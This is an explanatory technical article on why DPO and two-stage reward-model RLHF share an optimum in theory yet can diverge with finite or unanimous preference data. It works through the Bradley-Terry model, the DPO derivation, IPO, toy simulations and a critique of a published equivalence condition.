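# Why DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning stop being equivalent with finite data

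## What the equivalence says and what it needs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older procedure that OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT. RLHF first fits a separate model that scores responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce responses that score well. DPO fits the language model directly to the judgements, without a scoring model or trial and error. It uses the kind of loss that trains an ordinary yes-or-no classifier.

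DPO is appealing because it is stable, takes little compute and has a theorem behind it. The theorem states that the language model that minimises the DPO loss is the same one RLHF would have reached. Developers adopted DPO quickly, and Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, name Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo among the projects that used it. Yet they also cite several comparisons in which RLHF performed better, which should not happen if the two methods are the same. The theorem is correct, but it applies to the optima of the two methods, and training on a limited set of judgements can violate its conditions in several ways.

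### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The theory treats a language model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The training data consist of *preference pairs*, each with a prompt and two responses, one labelled preferred ($y_w$, the winner) and the other rejected ($y_l$, the loser). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source. The annotator preferred the second answer.

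A label of this sort records who won and nothing about the margin. To get scores out of wins and losses, both RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

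The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of winning. The odds of winning are $e$ raised to the reward difference, so a difference of $\ln 4$, about 1.39, gives odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. Equivalently, the reward difference is the logarithm of the odds.

The preference model uses only differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

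The Bradley-Terry model also makes a stronger assumption about people than it seems to. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that preferences fit the model if and only if, for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A sum to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B 80% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. Each preference implies a reward gap of $\ln 4$, so A's reward must exceed C's by $\ln 16$, which means people should pick A over C 16 times in 17, or about 94% of the time (own calculation). If they pick A only 80% of the time, no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages, even though these preferences are not irrational and consistently rank A above B and B above C.

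### Two-stage RLHF

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model to the preference pairs by maximum likelihood. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of $N$ pairs it minimises the average loss per pair,

$$L_{\text{BT}}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs in }\mathcal{D}} \log\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)),$$

which rewards the model for giving winners higher scores than losers. In practice developers usually take a language model, remove its output layer and attach one that produces a single number.

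The second stage trains the policy against the fitted reward, with a brake:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from the policy $\pi$. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy drifts away. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this drift. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it was fitted on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

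The objective averages over text sampled from the policy. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work here because the sampling step can't be differentiated, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). This requires generating text throughout training and keeping several large models in memory. Here, "two-stage RLHF" refers to this whole procedure, because some writers also count DPO as a form of RLHF.

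### The derivation of DPO

Start from the second stage with any reward $r$ at all. If the policy is free to be any distribution, the best one has a closed form:

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

So take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by $Z(x)$ to make the total come to one again. The proof is short. For a given prompt, dividing the objective by $\beta$ and collecting the logarithms turns it into

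$$\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The second term, including its minus sign, is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique maximiser.

This formula was known before DPO, and on its own it is not much use. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of its own optimal policy:

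$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The intractable sum is still there. But it depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry only ever uses the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Subtract one reward from the other and $\beta\log Z(x)$ disappears:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_r(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right].$$

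Call the bracket the *log-ratio gap* and write it $h_\pi$ for a policy $\pi$. It measures how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference policy does. Putting $\beta h_\pi$ in place of the reward difference in the first-stage loss gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l)\big)\big].$$

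Each term needs four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference. Each model can compute its two from the given responses without generating any text. One part of the gradient raises the log-probability of the winner, and the other lowers that of the loser. Each pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h_\pi)$, which is largest where the policy has shifted most towards the loser relative to the reference, regardless of which response the policy makes more probable.

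### In what sense a language model is a reward model

The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to the *implicit reward*, $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$. Any policy defines one, given a reference policy and a $\beta$. It is less obvious that rewards of this form are enough to replace an explicit reward model, which can output any numbers, because an implicit reward has to come from probabilities that sum to one.

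Rafailov and colleagues group rewards into classes, where two rewards are in the same class if their difference depends only on the prompt. Rewards in the same class predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy, so it doesn't matter which of them training finds. If $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, each class contains exactly one reward of the implicit form, the one whose $Z(x)$ equals one. Searching over all policies therefore covers every class of rewards exactly once.

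The word "secretly" can mislead because an implicit reward is relative to the reference policy. Wills and colleagues point out that a response can have a higher implicit reward than another and still be less probable under the model.

### One pair, both routes

Take one prompt with two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and people prefer A 80% of the time. (The numbers in this example are own calculations.)

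Two-stage RLHF fits the reward first. The loss is lowest when the predicted preference equals the observed one, so $\sigma(r_A - r_B) = 0.8$ and the reward difference is $\ln 4$. The second stage multiplies the reference odds, which are one to one, by $\exp(\ln 4/\beta) = 4^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the odds are four to one, so the policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Halving $\beta$, the weight on the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, squares the odds to sixteen to one, which gives probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06.

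The penalised objective confirms the first of these. With $r_A = \ln 4$, $r_B = 0$ and $\beta = 1$, staying at the reference policy gives an expected reward of 0.693 and no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 1.386 and a penalty of 0.693, so the objective is again 0.693. Answering A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 gives an expected reward of 1.109 and a penalty of 0.193, so the objective is 0.916, the highest possible value.

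DPO reaches the same policy in one step. Its loss on this pair is $-0.8\log\sigma(\beta h) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\beta h)$, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap of A over B. The loss is lowest at $\beta h = \ln 4$. With a uniform reference, $h$ is the log-odds of A over B under the policy, so the odds are $4^{1/\beta}$, as before.

DPO matches the prediction $\sigma(\beta h)$ to the 80% preference rate, and the policy follows from that prediction. The policy also equals the preference rate here, but only because the reference is uniform and $\beta = 1$.

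### Proposition 4

The DPO paper's argument for the equivalence assumes that human preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this assumption is unnecessary. Their paper is better known for criticising DPO and proposing an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), but in Proposition 4, in an appendix, they prove that if the Bradley-Terry loss has a minimiser, DPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with that minimiser as its reward, whether or not preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

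The proof uses two facts. For any reward $r$, the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy $\pi_r$, as derived above. And every policy is the optimal policy of its own implicit reward. If $r$ minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, then $\pi_r$ minimises the DPO loss, because the implicit reward of any policy with a lower DPO loss would have a lower Bradley-Terry loss than $r$. Conversely, if a policy minimises the DPO loss, the same argument shows that its implicit reward minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, and running the second stage on that reward recovers the policy.

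The proof makes no assumption about where the preferences came from. In the earlier example with three responses, people pick A over B, B over C and A over C each 80% of the time, and no rewards fit these preferences exactly. If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best fit spaces the rewards about 0.97 apart, which predicts 73% for the neighbouring pairs and 87% for A against C. At $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference policy, both routes then misdescribe the annotators in the same way, giving A, B and C probabilities of about 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09 (own calculation).

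*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) characterises that best fit in general as a KL projection, the member of the Bradley-Terry family closest to the real preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) derives the same match between DPO and RLHF for preferences pooled from people who disagree. It also states that the $\beta$ in the DPO loss must equal the $\beta$ in the RLHF penalty, so comparing DPO and PPO runs with different values of $\beta$ does not test the theorem.

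### The same proof on a finite dataset

Azar and colleagues write their proof with true preference probabilities, averaged over a whole population of prompts and responses. It is natural to assume that the equivalence therefore belongs to the limit of infinite data and fades as the data shrink. It does not. Take any finite list of $N$ preference pairs. For each pair on the list,

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_{\pi_r}(x,y_w,y_l)\big),$$

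because the two arguments are the same number. Add up the $N$ terms and divide by $N$, and the two losses agree on the dataset for every reward. The rest of the proof then goes through word for word, with "the loss on this dataset" in place of "the expected loss".

Suppose ten people compare A with B and eight choose A, although only 70% of everyone who might have been asked would. Two-stage RLHF fits a reward difference of $\ln 4$. With $\beta = 1$ and a uniform reference, the resulting policy chooses A with probability 0.8, instead of the 0.7 that unlimited data would have given. DPO also gives 0.8 (own calculation). Both methods have the same sampling error, so if finite data make them differ, they must do so by violating another assumption of the proof.

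### What the identity needs

The equivalence does not require the RLHF-optimal policy to give the preferred response of every pair the higher probability, although *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the two objectives are equivalent only if it does. A reference policy with a strong enough bias towards the wrong response violates this condition, yet the two methods still agree. If the reference in the example gives A only 0.1 and B 0.9, with the 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$ unchanged, RLHF multiplies odds of one to nine by four and gives A a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. DPO looks for a log-ratio gap of $\ln 4$ over the same reference and also arrives at 4/13 (own calculation). The policy still produces B more often than A, which may well be a bad outcome, but Yang and colleagues' reasonable complaint about this concerns the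 KL penalty and applies equally to both methods. The algebra of the derivation holds whichever response the optimal policy favours, and Proposition 4 has no such requirement.

The proof first requires a minimiser with finite rewards. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, restate a necessary and sufficient condition for a unique finite fit, which goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. In a tournament, the condition is that however the players are divided into two groups, someone in the first group has beaten someone in the second. For a language model, each prompt is a separate tournament and the responses are the players. With two responses, an eight-to-two vote satisfies the condition, but a ten-to-zero vote does not, because unanimous labels push the best-fitting reward difference to infinity. Fisch and colleagues observe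 that practical datasets often have one label per pair, or a few at most, so the condition frequently fails.

The comparisons must also determine the relative reward of every response that the policy could produce. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) separates this requirement from the previous one. The rewards are identified if a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, whereas wins running in both directions keep them finite. Suppose A beats B by eight votes to two, C beats D by the same score, and no comparison links the two pairs. The reward differences within the pairs are finite and well determined, but the difference between A and C could be anything (own calculation). An unseen response is the extreme case, because no comparison constrains its reward at all. Proposition 4 then holds only in a weaker form. Each best-fitting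 reward still has its matching best-fitting policy, but there are infinitely many of both, and a reward model and a DPO run are not guaranteed to reach a matching pair.

No text dataset can strictly meet these two requirements, because a prompt has far more possible responses than any dataset has comparisons. In practice, training relies on shared parameters, which let a comparison on one prompt affect the scores of responses to others. What the models can express therefore also matters.

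The equivalence proof assumes that the policy class contains the optimal policy for every reward in the reward class, and that the reward class contains the implicit reward of every policy in the policy class. Both conditions hold automatically for a *tabular policy*, which has a separate free parameter for every response, and Rafailov and colleagues derive the closed form for an unrestricted policy of this kind. In real systems, the reward model and policy can differ greatly in size. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites InstructGPT, where a reward model with 6 billion parameters guided a policy with 175 billion. The paper also compares the two methods under unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In that setting, both find the true optimal policy if the policy class contains it and the reward class contains the true reward. If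 the two classes correspond one to one, the methods perform equally even when neither class contains the truth. Without that correspondence, either method can beat the other, depending on which class is more limited, because a small reward model handicaps RLHF and a policy class too narrow to express the optimum handicaps DPO.

The equivalence also requires training to finish, because the theorem compares only the end points of the two methods. In two-stage RLHF, the KL penalty applies at every update, to text sampled from the current policy. The DPO loss has no such term. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) states that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution. In the earlier example, with a uniform reference, an 80% preference for A and $\beta = 1$, if DPO stops when the policy gives A a probability of 0.65, that policy is the exact RLHF optimum for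 a reward difference of 0.62 (own calculation). A reward model fully fitted to the same data would give a difference of 1.39.

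## One pair of responses with a unanimous label

The smallest dataset that breaks the conditions of the equivalence has one prompt, two responses, A and B, and one annotator's vote for A. In this dataset A wins 100% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a win probability of $\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta = r_A - r_B$ is the reward difference, and this probability is below one for every finite $\Delta$. The loss on the pair, $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, has no minimum and keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows, from 0.69 at a difference of zero to 0.31 at 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10 (own calculation).

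By the closed form for the optimal policy, the odds of B against A equal the reference odds times $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. These odds go to zero as $\Delta$ grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the probability of the rejected response goes to 0. Azar and colleagues based their case against DPO on this limit. The KL penalty constrains the policy less as a preference gets closer to certainty, and has no effect at certainty.

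The KL penalty can fail at every strength $\beta$ because the penalty for abandoning B is bounded, while the reward for answering A has no upper limit. A policy that always answers A has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(A))$ from the reference, which is only 0.69 when the reference gives A a probability of 0.5. Even at $\beta = 10$, the penalty is then only 6.9 (own calculation). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation, that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can therefore dominate the KL term.

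The problem begins before the preference rate reaches 100%, because the Bradley-Terry reward difference is the log-odds of winning, which rise more steeply as the rate nears 100%. Raising the rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward difference, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33% (own calculation).

### How few votes produce certainty

A few votes can easily be unanimous even when people disagree. Azar and colleagues use the example of a true preference of 0.8, for which the correct reward difference is only $\ln 4$. The chance that $n$ independent votes all agree is then $0.8^n + 0.2^n$, which is 100% for one vote, 52% for three, 33% for five and 11% for ten (own calculation).

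With one vote, the label also favors the less popular response 20% of the time. Training then pushes the probability of the response that most people prefer to 0, again with no limit on how strongly it pushes.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, warn against confusing one person's choice with a preference that everybody shares. If everybody shares the preference, an infinite probability ratio is the correct optimum, but if only one person's choice is known, more votes are needed. They also report that the vast majority of preference datasets either use a single rater or publish only the majority's choice. When only the majority's choice is published, a vote of four to one becomes a single row with A as the winner, and it enters the loss exactly as a vote of five to zero would. The published label is therefore unanimous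 even when the raters disagreed, although extra raters do make the winner more trustworthy. If each rater picks the better response 80% of the time, a majority of five picks it 94% of the time (own calculation).

### What beta changes

DPO's loss on the single pair is $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$, where $h$ is the log-ratio gap of A over B. It has the same shape as the reward model's loss and also has no minimum. The loss falls to 0.01 when $\beta h$ reaches 4.6. At $\beta = 1$ the gap is 4.6, and a policy that started from a uniform reference gives B a probability of 1%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the gap is 46, and B's probability is about $10^{-20}$ (own calculation). Both policies have a training loss of 0.01, which looks like the mark of a good classifier, so the developer can't tell them apart from the loss alone.

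So $\beta$ does not set the destination, but it does set the speed. Take the simplest policy, with the log-odds of A over B as its only parameter, and train it by plain gradient descent in small steps. Each step raises $h$ in proportion to $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Solving for the path gives

$$\beta h + e^{\beta h} - 1 = \beta^2 t,$$

where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps (own calculation). A small $\beta$ makes for a slow start, because the first step is proportional to $\beta/2$. Later on, $h$ grows roughly like $\log(\beta^2 t)/\beta$, so the run with the small $\beta$ overtakes the other and ends up much further from the reference. Neither run ever stops by itself.

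### Whether a separate reward model helps

In theory, two-stage RLHF has the same problem. A reward model fitted to the same single vote also needs an infinite reward difference, which is why Proposition 4 assumes that a minimiser exists. Yet Azar and colleagues expect RLHF to be more robust in practice. Developers regularise real reward models, which makes them underfit one-sided labels and keeps their rewards finite. The KL penalty can then still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) repeats the explanation.

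A small calculation supports half of that claim. Adding a mild penalty of $0.005\,\Delta^2$ to the reward model's loss on the unanimous pair makes the best-fitting reward difference $\Delta$ 3.36 instead of infinite. With a uniform reference, the second stage then gives A a probability of 0.97 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.66 at $\beta = 5$, so $\beta$ again controls how close the policy stays to the reference. But DPO produces the same two policies if the same penalty is applied to its $\beta h$, because the two losses are the same function of the same quantity (own calculation). The protection comes from the regularisation and does not require a separate reward model. Azar and colleagues themselves mention that developers can stop DPO early.

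Early stopping reveals a difference between DPO and two-stage RLHF. In two-stage RLHF, $\beta$ doesn't affect how the reward model is fitted, only how the reward gap $\Delta$ is then converted into a log-ratio gap of $\Delta/\beta$. In DPO, $\beta$ affects both this conversion and how far training gets. The table gives the log-ratio gap for each method after the same amount of gradient descent ($t = 100$), applied either to DPO or to the reward model, with the second stage of RLHF then solved exactly (own calculation).

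| $\beta$ | Gap under DPO, stopped early | Gap under two-stage RLHF, reward model stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 45.7 |
| 0.3 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

In two-stage RLHF, a larger $\beta$ always keeps the policy closer to the reference. Under early-stopped DPO, the gap first rises with $\beta$ and then falls, so a developer who changes $\beta$ can't be sure which way the policy will move. The top row is a problem for Azar and colleagues' argument, though, because at $\beta = 0.1$ the underfitted reward model leads to a gap of 46, the same extreme policy as before. To keep the policy near the reference, the reward has to be small compared with $\beta$ as well as finite. These figures assume plain gradient descent and a perfect second stage. Adaptive optimisers rescale the steps, and real PPO runs can stop well short of their optimum, which would restrain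 the policy in a way that neither theory describes.

### The derivation of IPO

Azar and colleagues did not want to depend on underfitting, so they changed the objective. They first write a general objective in which a policy's reward is an increasing function $\Psi$ of the probability that its response beats one drawn from $\mu$, the fixed distribution that generated the data. The objective also includes the usual KL penalty. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, this objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. The problem arises because the log-odds are infinite at a probability of 1.

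Their alternative, IPO, takes $\Psi$ to be the identity, so that the policy earns the probability itself:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The reward for a response is now its average win rate against $\mu$, written $p(y \succ \mu)$, which can't exceed 1. Everything else about the objective is as in RLHF, so the closed form for the optimal policy still applies. Taking the log-ratio of two responses gives

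$$h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = \frac{p(y\succ\mu) - p(y'\succ\mu)}{\beta}.$$

Azar and colleagues turn the equation into a least-squares problem, which avoids having to estimate the win rates and run reinforcement learning on them. The problem is to find the policy whose log-ratio gaps are closest, in squared error, to the right-hand side.

The data contain votes rather than win rates, so the loss needs a substitute for the difference between the win rates. Let $I$ be 1 if the first response of a pair won and 0 if it lost. Azar and colleagues prove that substituting $I$ for that difference changes the expected loss only by a constant. This holds only over the whole population, because for a particular pair, A against B, the average of $I$ is the chance that A beats B, not the difference between their win rates. Over the population, the substitution works because both responses come independently from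 $\mu$ and $h$ is a term for one response minus the same term for the other, so the votes affect the expected loss only through each response's overall win rate.

Each recorded pair then counts twice, once with the winner first ($I = 1$) and once with the loser first ($I = 0$). With $h$ for the gap of winner over loser,

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h^2\Big] = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

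The last term is a constant, and dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\Big(h_\pi(x,y_w,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\right].$$

The proceedings version of the paper multiplies this by $\beta$, which changes the size of the training steps and not the solution.

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whereas IPO's loss is lowest at a gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and rises beyond it. Suppose there are two responses, the preference for A is unanimous, and both $\mu$ and the reference are uniform. A's win rate against $\mu$ is then 3/4, because half of its comparisons are with itself and each counts as half a win. B's win rate is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so IPO gives A a probability of $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$, while DPO gives it 1. For $\beta$ of 0.1, 1 and 5, IPO's probability is 0.993, 0.62 and 0.52 (own calculation), so a strong penalty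 keeps the policy near the reference under IPO but not under DPO.

### What the finite target costs

IPO optimises a different objective rather than repairing the estimate of the RLHF policy, and it differs from RLHF even where DPO and RLHF agree. Suppose thousands of people vote on A and B and 80% choose A. At $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference, DPO and RLHF both give A a probability of 0.8, while IPO settles at a gap of $0.3/\beta$ and gives A only 0.57. IPO's advantage is that its error stays limited when votes are scarce. A single vote for A produces a gap of $0.5/\beta$, two thirds larger than the $0.3/\beta$ that unlimited votes would produce, whereas DPO's gap after a single vote is infinite (own calculation).

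IPO's finite target is also the same for every pair with one label. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that IPO therefore trains too aggressively on near-ties, where the true reward difference is below 1/2, and too conservatively on clear wins, where it is larger. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 1/2 corresponds to a 62% preference (own calculation), so IPO treats each single vote as if 62 people in 100 had agreed with it. This isn't a bad guess from one vote, but it ignores how obvious the choice was.

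*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for overfitting in any method that relies on a parametric preference model such as Bradley-Terry, including RLHF pipelines as well as DPO. That fits the argument so far, in which the infinity comes from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to a unanimous label, whether the method is DPO or reinforcement learning.

### The simulations

Azar and colleagues tested the argument on toy problems with no prompt and three responses, a, b and c. The policy was tabular, with one free parameter per response. They trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing random batches of nine pairs. They repeated every run with ten random seeds and tried several values of $\beta$.

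The IPO paper's first dataset has one vote on each pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO converged to always answering a at every $\beta$ tested, while the IPO policy stayed spread out when $\beta$ was large. With a uniform reference, IPO's target gap in log-probability is the same for all three pairs. The policy can't meet all three targets because the gap between a and c must equal the sum of the other two. The exact solution is a compromise, with a gap of $1/(3\beta)$ between a and b and between b and c. At $\beta = 1$, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 (own calculation).

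In a second example, one response never wins. The paper argues that this case is much more common in real data, because when there are many possible responses and few comparisons, some responses will appear once and lose. It reports that DPO pushed such a response's probability to 0 regardless of $\beta$, while under IPO the probability varied smoothly with $\beta$.

The dataset they print for this example can't have produced the result. It consists of two votes, a over b and b over a, which cancel, and c does not appear in it. DPO's gradient is zero at the reference, the reference is already optimal for the ratio of a to b, and nothing in the loss moves c. IPO would also stay at the reference (own calculation). Random batches of nine can't split evenly between two votes, so a real run would jitter, but the jitter would not tend to drive the probability of c to zero. The November 2023 preprint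 by Azar and colleagues and the 2024 proceedings version print the same two votes, so the later version does not settle the matter.

Most likely a third vote is missing, one in which b beats c. Adding it would fit the description, in which c never wins and nobody compares a with c. It would also produce the reported behaviour, in which DPO sends the probability of c to zero, while IPO keeps a and b level and puts the log-probability of c lower by $1/(2\beta)$, which gives c a probability of 0.23 at $\beta = 1$ (own calculation). With that vote added, the example is another case of a unanimous label. It doesn't cover responses that are absent from the data, on which IPO fails in its own way.

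The proceedings version adds a test with four responses and known preference rates. The first three form a cycle, the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favours the fourth response and DPO favours the first, which they attribute to the 99% preference rate. The DPO result does not follow from the DPO loss if all pairs are equally common, because the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by their average win rate. This gives the fourth response the highest reward, about 0.85 above the first. DPO favours the first only if the data contain the 99% pair far more often than the others (own calculation).

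None of these tests involves a language model, and a finite target does not guarantee a better model. IPO did worse than DPO when Yang and colleagues compared them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of a baseline model, IPO won 20.4% of comparisons and DPO won 25.1%, after correcting for answer length.

### Yang and colleagues' condition on the reference

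Yang and colleagues, who presented their paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, blame the reference policy for the break between DPO and RLHF. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w|x) - \log\pi(y_l|x)$ measure how much more probable a policy makes the winner than the loser, so that the log-ratio gap is $h_\pi = \delta_\pi - \delta_{\text{ref}}$. The RLHF optimum for a reward difference $\Delta$ is

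$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

In this notation, the condition that their theorem calls necessary and sufficient for equivalence is $\delta^* > 0$ on every pair.

One case that violates this has $\beta = 1$, a true reward difference of 1, and a reference that strongly favours the loser, with $\delta_{\text{ref}} = -3$. Then $\delta^* = -2$, so RLHF raises the winner's probability from 0.05 to 0.12 and leaves it there. According to the theorem, DPO should end up at a different probability.

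If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, 73% of them favour the winner and 27% the other response. The DPO loss is then lowest at $h = 1$, so DPO, like RLHF, stops at $-3 + 1 = -2$ (own calculation). The two also matched in the earlier example with a reference of 0.1 and 0.9. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the winner and the data record that share, perfect DPO and perfect RLHF both multiply the reference odds by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$ for any reference policy.

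If every label favors the winner, DPO goes past $-2$ and through zero towards infinity. It also overshoots from a good reference. If $\delta_{\text{ref}} = +3$, the RLHF optimum for the true reward is 4, which satisfies Yang and colleagues' condition, but DPO on unanimous labels still goes past 4.

Their proof has the same feature. To show that the RLHF optimum is not optimal for DPO, Yang and colleagues take the RLHF policy, shift it slightly towards the winner so that $\delta$ rises by $2\epsilon$, and compute the change in the DPO loss. For a pair that makes up a fraction $p_0$ of the data it is

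$$p_0\,\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta)}{\sigma(\Delta + 2\beta\epsilon)},$$

which is negative, so the shifted policy is better. The reference policy has dropped out of this expression. If the argument works, it works for every reference, including those for which the other half of the theorem asserts equivalence.

The shift lowers the loss because the loss includes no votes for the other response. With $\Delta = 1$ and unanimous labels, a shift of 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.11. If the loss also includes the 27% of votes that go the other way, the same shift raises it by 0.02 (own calculation). The half of the proof that asserts equivalence has a corresponding gap. It treats the RLHF optimum as a stationary point of the DPO loss, but with unanimous labels that loss has no stationary point at any finite $\delta$.

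So the theorem compares DPO trained on unanimous labels with RLHF given the true reward. If the reward model had learned from the same labels, its reward difference would also have gone to infinity. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues concede that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the sign of $\delta^*$, and they attribute the divergence to DPO's optimum lying at infinity. The optimum lies there because the labels are unanimous, and no condition on the reference changes that.

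### The case for their concern

The practical concern remains even though the theorem fails. In the example with $\delta^* = -2$, both methods produce a model that generates the loser about seven times as often as the winner. DPO's usual training metric still counts the pair as correct because the winner has the higher implicit reward.

Yang and colleagues add that RLHF's failures are at least visible. Its developer sees the reward and the KL penalty as separate numbers, and can lower $\beta$ or improve the reward model. The DPO loss falls whether or not training is failing. This is a fair point about how people monitor training, but tracking $\delta$ as well would take little extra computation, since DPO already computes the four log-probabilities that give it.

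The situation is also common. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and $\beta = 0.1$, they find that 45.5% of preference pairs violate their condition. The reference gaps have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward, $\Delta/\beta$, is 0.20. A correction of 0.20 implies an average reward difference of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5% under Bradley-Terry (own calculation), so the reward scores are probably not on a log-odds scale. A more realistic difference of 1 would give a correction of 10, which would make some pairs satisfy the condition but is still small compared with 46.7. Length also matters, because winners tend to be longer and length lowers a response's probability regardless of its quality, as Chen and colleagues note.

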